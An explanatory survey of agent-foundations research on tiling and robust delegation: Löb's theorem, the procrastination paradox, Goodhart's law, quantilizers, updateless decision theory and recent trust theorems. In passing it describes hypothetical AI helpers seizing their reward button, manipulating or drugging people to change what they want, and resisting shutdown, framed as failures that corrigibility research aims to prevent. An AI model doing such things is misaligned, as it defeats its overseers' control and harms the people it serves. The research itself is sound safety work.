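A logical inductor does not make decisions, and its guarantees hold only in the long run, with poor bounds on how long that is. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the same work, lists both among its drawbacks. Because of the second, the guarantees give little assurance to an agent about to make one irreversible change to itself. The theorem also concerns the inductor's own later states, but a parent may want to build a child with a different design.

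An agent can act badly even if all its beliefs are true. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that can take either $5 or $10 and wants as much money as possible. It spends a long time searching for a proof that taking the $5 pays more. If it finds one, it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10. Let S be the sentence "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get nothing."

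If S were provable, the agent would find the proof and take the $5, which would make the first half of S true. The second half would also be true, because the agent would not take the $10, and in logic an "if" sentence with a false condition counts as true. The agent can follow this argument, so it can prove "if S is provable, S is true." By Löb's theorem, it can then prove S, so it takes the $5. An earlier self that trusted everything this agent believed would have been right about those beliefs but would still have ended up with the smaller sum.

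### An agent smaller than its world

*Embedded Agency*, which Demski and Garrabrant first released in 2018, contrasts two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game from outside, can hold the whole game in mind, and never has to think about his own brain. Most theories of rational choice describe someone like him. Emmy is part of the world she is trying to change. She is too small to hold a full model of it, and is made of parts she can alter.

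In those theories, a learner starts with a list of all the ways the world might be and crosses them off as evidence comes in, so its later plans fit with its earlier ones. Emmy can't start with a complete list, so her later self may work against her earlier self. She may also need to improve herself or build something more capable to reach her goals. This leads to the problem Demski and Garrabrant call robust delegation, which is how an agent can get a more capable successor or helper to pursue its goals.

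"Embedded Agency" gives three examples of robust delegation. In the first, a human wants to build an AI system that can be trusted to help with human goals. In the second, which is the tiling problem, an agent wants to be sure that its future selves will pursue its goals. In the third, which the paper treats as a harder version of tiling, an agent wants to build a successor more intelligent than itself.

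The successor also faces a problem, because it could fully intend to help and still not know what would count as help. Demski and Garrabrant compare this to trying to help a toddler achieve its goals. The toddler's picture of the world makes little sense, and by choosing your questions carefully you could make it seem to want almost anything. The gap in ability also makes it hard for the original agent to plan ahead on the successor's behalf. Updateless decision theory, for instance, has an agent choose its responses to all possible observations in advance. With two actions and twenty possible observations, the less capable earlier self must choose among more than a million combinations of responses.

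Demski and Garrabrant see no deep difference between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals over time. An embedded agent's future self, like a successor, is part of the world that the agent's present actions affect. Whether the agent edits its own code or writes a new program and switches itself off, it leaves behind a machine running some particular code.

In a comment on *Robust Delegation* (2018), the "Embedded Agency" instalment on this subject, Garrabrant worried that readers would not see the problem as a basic part of agency, because most of the discussion concerns two agents. It looks much more basic when framed as how one agent can keep pursuing its goals over time. People feel that the two problems are different because they find it much easier to change themselves than to clone themselves and change the clone, but Garrabrant does not consider that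 difference fundamental.

This is most convincing for a program that can copy its goals exactly, which a person building an AI system can't do. Demski and Garrabrant agree that building another agent more directly raises the problem of giving it the right goals.

### Too little trust and too much

Demski and Garrabrant write that a theory of trust in one's future self must walk a "narrow line" between two problems. The first is the Löbian obstacle, which makes an agent inconsistent if it trusts its future self because it trusts all its own proofs. The second is the procrastination paradox, which affects agents that trust their future selves without good reason.

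Suppose an agent must press a button once, on any day. Each morning it waits if it can prove that it will press the button on a later day. Otherwise it presses the button.

- **Monday.** The agent knows that on Tuesday it will follow the same rule. Its Tuesday self will therefore either press the button or have a proof that a later self will. The agent trusts that proof, so it concludes that a press will come either way, and leaves the button alone.
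- **Tuesday.** The agent reasons in the same way about Wednesday, and waits.
- **Every day after that.** The argument works just as well, so the agent never presses the button.

Each day the agent falsely believes that it will press the button later. It never runs into a contradiction, because no number of days without a press proves that it won't press the button tomorrow. Its reasoning can therefore be consistent without being sound. An agent limited by the Löbian obstacle does better here because it cannot rely on Tuesday's proofs, so it presses the button on Monday. But for the same reason, it would struggle to leave any task to its later selves.

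A deadline removes the paradox. If Sunday is the last day, the agent has no later self to rely on, so it presses the button then. A penalty for delay also removes it. If each day's wait reduces the value of the press by 1%, waiting is worth at most 99% as much as pressing now, so an agent that maximizes value presses at once. Most real tasks have deadlines or penalties for delay, so it is reasonable to doubt that the paradox matters in practice. The argument for studying it is that people can see at once that somebody has to press the button, and a system that misses something so simple may reason badly elsewhere. Agents with reflective oracles can make the same mistake. The oracle's output can be that a press is certain to come, every day, and these outputs are consistent with each other even though no agent ever presses.

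Some constructions from 2013 already avoided both dangers, so researchers needed harder tests to find their remaining flaws. *Vingean Reflection: Open Problems* describes an agent that proves a difficult theorem, records it in a notebook, and reads the note a week later. Because of the Löbian obstacle, it cannot conclude from the note that the theorem is true. In another test, an agent sees an exact copy of itself choose an action in the same situation. It knows that the copy acts only on proofs of safety, but it cannot save time by taking the same action.

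A commenter doubted that the agent should imitate the copy. If a reliable forecaster told the agent what it was about to do, the agent would infer that the action was safe and take it, whatever it was, even though nobody had checked. In response, the post's author specified that the copy must have made the decision on its own.

### Why the results covered only "good enough"

Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing results applied only to limited kinds of agent, such as satisficers, which accept any option that clears a fixed threshold. A parent agent can easily pass such a threshold on to a child. If the parent needs an outcome worth at least 90 points, and trusts the child's proofs that its actions will achieve this, the parent can approve the child without knowing which action it will choose.

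Suppose an agent that seeks the best outcome has a plan worth 92 points, but could instead build a child to look for a better one. To compare the two options, it must estimate the value of the child's choice before the child has made it. Classical decision theory can supply that estimate only by working out what the child will do, which the Vingean principle rules out. Satisficers avoid the comparison, but they make the absurd choices that Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had described.

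### Giving a successor the right goals

An agent that builds a helper from scratch must also give it the right goals, a task researchers call value loading. People cannot state exactly what they want, and a system that searches hard for the highest-scoring option magnifies small errors in the score. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, named after Charles Goodhart, who observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse when people use it for control. Demski and Garrabrant distinguish four forms of the law.

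- **Regressional.** A coach who picks basketball players by height will tend to be disappointed, because height is only an imperfect guide to ability.
- **Extremal.** A measure that works well in ordinary cases may fail completely in the extreme cases that a powerful search reaches.
- **Causal.** People carry umbrellas when it rains, but carrying an umbrella will not make it rain.
- **Adversarial.** Other agents may deliberately manipulate the measure.

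A quantilizer is an agent designed to limit the extremal form. It starts with a range of options that people trust, in the sense that the score is wrong by no more than some amount c on average. It keeps only the top-scoring fraction f of these options and picks one of them at random. Even if all the error lies in the options it keeps, it overestimates its choice by at most c/f on average. If c is 0.1 points, keeping the top 10% limits the average overestimate to 1 point. Keeping only the top 1% leads to a higher-scoring choice on average, but raises the limit to 10 points.

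Quantilizers connect Goodhart's law to tiling. In *Robust Delegation*, Demski and Garrabrant say that quantilization does not seem likely to tile, because a quantilizer has no special reason to keep its method when it improves itself or builds another agent. Its score measures results, so building a successor that chooses cautiously earns no extra points for the caution. If one of its options is to build an agent that always takes the highest-scoring action, that option might well be among the top 1%. This argument is informal, but it shows why tiling could matter even for a safety measure that doesn't involve formal proofs.

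Another approach is to have the helper learn what people value. If people reward it by pressing a button, a capable helper has a reason to seize the button. One remedy is for the helper to judge every plan by its current measure of value, so that a plan to tamper with the measure gets no credit for the high scores the altered measure would give. But if the measure refers to what people want, the helper may find it easier to change what they want than to provide it, for example by giving them a drug that makes them want only the drug. Demski and Garrabrant therefore look for "stable pointers" to values, which would guide the helper without giving it a reason to tamper with what they point to.

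### What changed after 2014

The 2014 agenda treated Vingean reflection separately from error tolerance and value specification. Demski and Garrabrant list Vingean reflection, value learning and corrigibility (a successor's willingness to accept correction) together as the main open problems in robust delegation. They add Goodhart's law and the successor's side of the problem.

Demski and Garrabrant's framing of tiling applies to any agent that learns, even one that never rewrites its code. This weakens one of Christiano's objections to tiling's importance, that the series of self-improvements would be short. It does not answer his other objection, that researchers would probably solve the problem anyway.

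The intelligence explosion and the demand for extremely high confidence became less prominent. The Löbian obstacle, previously one of the agenda's two stated problems in this area, was now one side of the narrow line. The Vingean principle remained central. The models of trust had changed less than the framing, and "Embedded Agency" still cited Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's 2013 draft as an example of a model that respected the principle.

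## Abram Demski's return to tiling with expected-utility agents (2024–2026)

Demski worked full-time on MIRI's agent foundations team from 2017 until he lost the post in mid-2024. In his funding request on Manifund, a website where donors fund research, he says that MIRI has disbanded the programme and that he knows of nobody else from the earlier tiling work who still pursues it. He considers tiling perhaps the best-motivated approach in theoretical AI safety, but thinks it may come too late to help, because progress has been slow and research this abstract often takes decades to reach practical use.

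Demski's later work is about trust between two agents. One agent, the trustor, could modify the other, the trustee. The trustor trusts the trustee if it does not prefer to modify it, and this can depend on which modifications are available. *Understanding Trust*, which he wrote with Norman Hsia and Paul Rapoport in March 2025, gives four uses for results about this kind of trust.

When both agents are AI systems, designers could use such results to judge whether a safety property will last. Demski argues on Manifund that designers should want to know this even about systems that nobody plans to let modify themselves. He doesn't think a protected meta-level settles the question for learning systems, because designers don't know how to rule out that training has produced an agent inside the system with its own views on self-improvement.

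When a person is the trustor and an AI system the trustee, the question is whether the people who built the system would have reason to wish they had designed it differently. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport think this may matter even more than trust between AI systems, because it bears on which properties are worth preserving. When the roles are reversed, trust becomes a model of corrigibility. An AI system that trusts people in this sense does not want to stop them from switching it off, or to manipulate them into leaving it on. This is demanding, because people most need to correct a system when its judgement is bad, and it may then misjudge them too.

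Trust can also serve as a test of rationality for any agent. A decision theory fails the test if an agent that follows it would choose to replace it. Causal decision theory, which evaluates actions only by what they can cause, fails in Newcomb's problem. In this problem, a reliable predictor puts $1 million in a closed box only if it expects the agent to leave behind an open box containing $1,000. An agent that follows causal decision theory takes both boxes, because its choice can't change what is in the closed box. But if it could change itself before the prediction, it would become an agent that takes only the closed box.

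### From proofs to probabilities

Demski has lost interest in the Löbian approach. He thinks results about probabilistic agents can be strong enough, and that they need solutions that look much less suspicious. He also thinks maximising expected value is a better model of how agents behave. In his view, researchers should try to prove safety properties of a whole system instead of making the system prove that each action is safe.

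Demski, Hsia and Rapoport rely on a 2013 observation by AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. This observation seems to conflict with the 2014 agenda, in which Soares and Fallenstein reported that many Gödelian obstacles carry over to early probabilistic logics.

The theorem can fail if "T proves" in Löb's argument is replaced with "the agent is at least 99% sure". The self-referential sentence L then means "if the agent is at least 99% sure of L, then A". Suppose the agent is 99% sure of L, and also 99% sure that it is that sure. Each belief has a 1% chance of being false, so together they guarantee only 98% confidence in A. The next step requires 99%, so the argument fails.

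This observation removes one reason to think self-trust is impossible, but it does not show that any agent has it, and Armstrong gave no positive tiling result. It also does not refute Soares and Fallenstein, because Löb's theorem was not the only obstacle. An agent that Löb's theorem does not block can still fall into the procrastination paradox, and a theory of probability still needs a way to handle sentences about its own probabilities.

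### Updateless decision theory

Demski, Hsia and Rapoport study agents that use updateless decision theory (UDT), which the computer engineer Wei Dai proposed in 2009. A UDT agent picks the response it would have wanted to commit to before making its observations.

The counterfactual mugging problem shows the difference this makes. Omega, a being that predicts you perfectly, tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $10. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $100, but only if you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying only loses you money, and under most decision theories you should refuse. But before the toss, a commitment to pay is worth 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45 on average. An agent that would refuse therefore has a reason to change itself before the toss, while a UDT agent has no such reason because it would pay anyway.

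Dai's original version, UDT 1.0, considers one observation at a time. For an observation o, it chooses the action a that maximises

E[u | I respond to o with a]

Here u is the agent's utility, a number that measures how good the outcome is. E is the expected value under the agent's prior, its beliefs before observing anything.

In 2010 Dai found that this version can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose you ask an agent to press a red or a green button, then erase its memory of the choice, tell it that this is its second turn, and ask again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise.

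Let q be the probability the agent gives to its other self pressing red. Pressing red is then worth 5q dollars on average, and pressing green is worth 10(1 − q). Red is worth more whenever q is above 2/3. If q is 0.9, for example, red is worth $4.50 and green only $1. Both selves can reason this way, press red, and end up with $5.

Dai's revised version, UDT 1.1, chooses a policy, which is a complete list of responses to all possible observations. It picks the policy π that maximises

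E[u | my policy is π]

This compares the pairs of responses directly, so the agent presses green both times.

The buttons also show why UDT 1.0 does not always tile. Suppose the agent could press green on its first turn and also alter itself to press green on its second. That would be worth $10, far more than either button alone when q is 0.9, so the agent would modify itself.

### Two easy theorems

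In *Understanding Trust*, a self-modifying action is one that fixes the agent's responses to certain other observations. Each such action has a twin that looks the same from outside but leaves the agent's responses unchanged. For example, if the action is a robot rewiring its circuits with a soldering iron, the twin is the robot pretending to do so. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport construct what they call the effective policy by replacing every self-modifying action in a policy with its twin and writing in the responses that the original actions would have forced. The effective policy has the same outward behaviour as the original but no self-modification.

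They also assume that the world is fair, meaning that an agent's success depends only on its effective policy. An agent may do worse because it walked east, which it could have avoided, but not because it was written in C++ instead of Python. Some assumption like this seems unavoidable, because any agent would have a reason to change in a world where keeping its properties made it do worse.

By Theorem 1, fairness is enough to ensure that a UDT 1.1 agent never strictly prefers to modify itself, because any self-modifying policy is worth exactly as much as its effective policy, which contains no self-modification. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport find this result unsatisfying because the agent settles every response in one enormous calculation. It never has to trust a later decision that it cannot foresee, which is the situation the Vingean principle is about.

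UDT 1.0 is more promising, because it chooses each response while still uncertain about the others. Theorem 2 covers this version but needs a further assumption, Policy Coordination. This assumption requires that if a policy is at least as good overall as the agent's own, then each of its responses, judged separately, is at least as good as the agent's. The red button example violates this assumption because pressing green both times is the best policy, but green looks worse on each turn when q is 0.9.

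With this assumption, the proof is again short. Fairness implies that the effective version of the agent's policy is as good as the policy itself. Policy Coordination then implies that each of its ordinary actions is at least as good as the self-modifying action it replaces. But the assumption nearly amounts to the conclusion. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport call it "bold and unjustifiable", since the agent trusts itself only because they have assumed it thinks its own decisions are good.

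### A theorem about trusting an unknown choice

Theorem 3 also concerns UDT 1.0, but here the agent reasons about how it makes decisions. The formalism does not order the agent's observations in time, but it is easier to follow if we imagine that the agent chooses an action now and will make another choice later. The theorem has five assumptions.

- **Limited Self-Modification.** A self-modifying action fixes exactly one other response, and that response is not itself self-modifying.
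- **Fine-Grained Fairness.** A self-modifying action is worth the same as its harmless twin would be if the agent were going to give the forced response anyway.
- **Faith in Joint Argmax.** "Argmax" means the option with the highest value. Consider the best possible pair of actions, one now and one later. If the agent learns only that its later choice will be the one from the best pair, without learning which choice that is, it must expect to do at least as well as the best pair would.
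- **Action Coordination.** The agent is certain that the later choice that looks best on its own is also the one from the best pair.
- **Knowledge of Decision Procedure.** The agent is certain that it will follow UDT 1.0 later, and so will make whichever choice looks best on its own.

Let m be a self-modifying action that would force the response r later, and let V be the agent's expected utility. An ordinary action is one that modifies nothing. The proof that m is no better than the best ordinary action goes as follows.

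1. V(m) = V(the twin of m now, r later), by Fine-Grained Fairness.
2. This is at most V(the best ordinary action now, r later), since the twin is itself an ordinary action.
3. That is at most V(the best pair), since the agent may do better with a later response other than r.
4. That is at most V(the best ordinary action now, and later whichever response belongs to the best pair), by Faith in Joint Argmax.
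5. This equals V(the best ordinary action now, and later whichever response looks best on its own), by Action Coordination.
6. This equals V(the best ordinary action now), by Knowledge of Decision Procedure. The agent already knew that it would choose in this way, so the extra condition tells it nothing new.

The agent trusts its later choice because it knows how it will make that choice, even though it never learns what the choice will be. Deep Blue's programmers similarly trusted moves they could not predict. The theorem applies to an agent that seeks the best outcome, whereas the earlier results covered only agents that accept anything good enough.

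The theorem still excludes coordination problems by assumption. When q is 0.9, red looks best on its own but the best pair is green and green, so the Action Coordination assumption fails. The theorem also rules out only a strict preference for self-modification. It does not determine what an agent does when it is indifferent between modifying itself and leaving itself alone.

### What the theorem asks of the agent

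Demski, Hsia and Rapoport criticise Faith in Joint Argmax more than any other assumption. They compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know which move it is. The agent need not know its later choice, but it must estimate the value of that choice as well as if it did. They call this "almost a violation of the Vingean Principle".

Theorem 3 assumes that an agent can value its successor's choice before the successor makes it, but does not show how. Demski and Garrabrant had already identified this problem. An agent with limited time could undervalue that choice. Suppose it has checked one later move in detail and values it at 9 points, but has only a rough idea of how well its later self tends to choose and values an unspecified choice at 8. It will then want to force the move it has checked, even though its later self could find that move too, or a better one.

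The limit on self-modification is also severe. In real systems, a change to the source code could alter every later response at once. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport expect that the limit can be relaxed considerably, but not removed for agents that learn. An agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change was good, because it will never have seen all the consequences. The formalism also requires that every modification be certain to work.

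Finally, the proof places expected values inside other expected values, so the agent must have accurate beliefs about its own beliefs. Christiano's probabilistic logic from 2013 allows some reasoning of this kind without contradiction, but no real computer could carry it out. The obstacles that Soares and Fallenstein described could therefore return when someone tries to build an agent that meets the proof's assumptions.

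### An updateless agent that has to think

As a remedy, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport propose basing UDT on logical induction, the 2016 model of a reasoner with limited time. They prefer to call such a reasoner's uncertainty computational rather than logical.

UDT relies on an agent's earliest beliefs, but a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything, because it has done little reasoning yet. An agent that kept every commitment it made based on those beliefs could behave absurdly. The agent needs to use what it later works out while still keeping the commitments that are worth keeping.

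Another version of counterfactual mugging shows when the two go together. This time the coin is biased, every degree of bias is equally likely, and you see some practice tosses before the one that counts. Suppose that after tails, Omega asks only what you would have done after seeing these same practice tosses. You should then use them to estimate the chance of heads and agree to pay if it is below 10/11. At exactly that chance, the average loss from paying $10 equals the average gain from the $100.

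Suppose instead that Omega averages over all the practice tosses you might have seen, and gives you the $100 with the overall probability that you would pay. You should then pay regardless of what the practice tosses show, because being willing to pay after any particular set of tosses raises your chance of getting the $100 in every world where the final toss is tails, including worlds where you saw different practice tosses.

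So a UDT agent uses new information as an ordinary agent would, unless its response affects what happens in worlds where it saw something different. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport want the same to hold for information an agent gains by thinking. But they do not yet know how to achieve this, partly because it is unclear what counts as an observation when an agent has only thought for longer.

They suggest treating the agent's entire list of beliefs as the observation. But a logical inductor assigns probabilities to only finitely many sentences at any time, and a sentence that lists all of them is far longer than any sentence on the list. The inductor therefore has no probability for the observation that UDT needs.

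Sam Eisenstat proposed a way around this in unpublished work. His method adds probabilities for these very long sentences and requires that today's probability for any sentence equal the average of the probabilities the agent might have tomorrow. The agent then treats each day's new beliefs as something it has observed. The requirement is still too weak, because an agent could satisfy it by being certain that its beliefs will never change. It would then have given zero probability to every change that actually occurs.

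Demski, Hsia and Rapoport conjecture, but have not proved, that a few more requirements would be enough for a more realistic tiling theorem. One is that the expected value of a sum should equal the sum of the expected values. Another, from Demski's collaborator Martín Soto, is that an agent that believes a general rule should also believe its particular cases, however long the sentences that state them. According to Manifund, Demski hoped to improve on a limited tiling result by Eisenstat for decisions based on logical induction.

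Even a full solution might reveal little about when people can trust AI systems. Demski expects it to apply mainly to AI systems that trust each other and whose values are completely fixed. People are unsure what they value, disagree with one another, and may not describe the world in the same terms as an AI system. Demski plans to extend the theory to each of these cases, but calls his ideas about the last one "murky and speculative".

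### Later work by Payor and Demski

While some others abandoned proofs, James Payor still used them in *Working through a small tiling result*, posted in May 2025. The post solves the chocolate puzzle by proving that safety proofs will exist later. Payor credits the basic idea to someone called Giles, who had stated it 13 years earlier, before MIRI's draft on the Löbian obstacle.

Demski still expects reasoning like Löb's to matter when agents need to cooperate, but hopes to replace the theorem with a simpler result known as Payor's lemma. Payor describes the idea behind it as "cooperate when you can prove your opponents would cooperate if you did". Let x be the sentence "everyone cooperates", and suppose that T proves this:

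*If T proves "Prov(x) → x", then x.*

The lemma is that T then proves x. If T proves x, it also proves the weaker claim Prov(x) → x, and x follows by the supposition. So T proves Prov(x) → x. T also proves that Prov(x) → x is provable, so the supposition gives x. Unlike Löb's proof, this one needs no specially constructed sentence that refers to itself.

Demski's own next paper grew out of a talk he gave at a conference at Carnegie Mellon University, where Scott Garrabrant suggested that the theorems might improve if UDT agents at different decision points could communicate. This would naturally help with the red and green buttons, since an agent could leave its later self the message "I pressed green" and the later self wouldn't have to guess. In his working notes for "Communication & Trust", posted online as abramdemski (2025), Demski says that his first proof sketch was wrong and that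 he discarded several drafts. He also used the work to test how much the AI model Claude 4 could help with the details of a theorem.

Demski had earlier complained that AI models were worse than useless for this kind of research because they produced convincing but false proofs. But by 2026 he was doing a lot of what he called "vibe research", after "vibe coding", in which people describe the software they want and an AI model writes it. He wrote that he had many ideas for the next tiling theorem and was trying to narrow them down to an achievable step.

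He has also been training others to do this work. Four students, including Hsia, joined his project at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, in early 2025. He also became a mentor at MATS, a research training programme. In one description of his project there, on MATS's *Abram Demski* page, the starting point is an agent that trusts itself, and knowledge of UDT is more important for applicants than knowledge of logical induction.

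According to another MATS description, Demski now gives less priority to perfecting decision theory and wants a model somewhat closer to what happens in leading AI companies. The agents in this model update on what they observe. One logical inductor represents the progress of human science and philosophy, a second represents the progress of AI, and the question is when the first should trust the second.
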